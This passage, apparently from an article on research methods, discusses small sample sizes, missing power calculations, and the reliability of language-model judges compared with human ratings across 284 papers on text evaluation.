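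Sample size adds to the uncertainty. Among papers that reported their sample size, the median was 170 texts. With 170 yes-or-no judgments in each paper, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points, even if both teams used identical methods. None of the 284 papers calculated in advance how many texts it needed.

Half of the papers also used language models as judges, which researchers often test against human ratings. If a judge agrees with the human ratings in one paper but not in another, it may be less reliable on the second paper's texts, or the second paper's raters may have followed different instructions. Readers can't check which explanation is right without seeing both sets of instructions.
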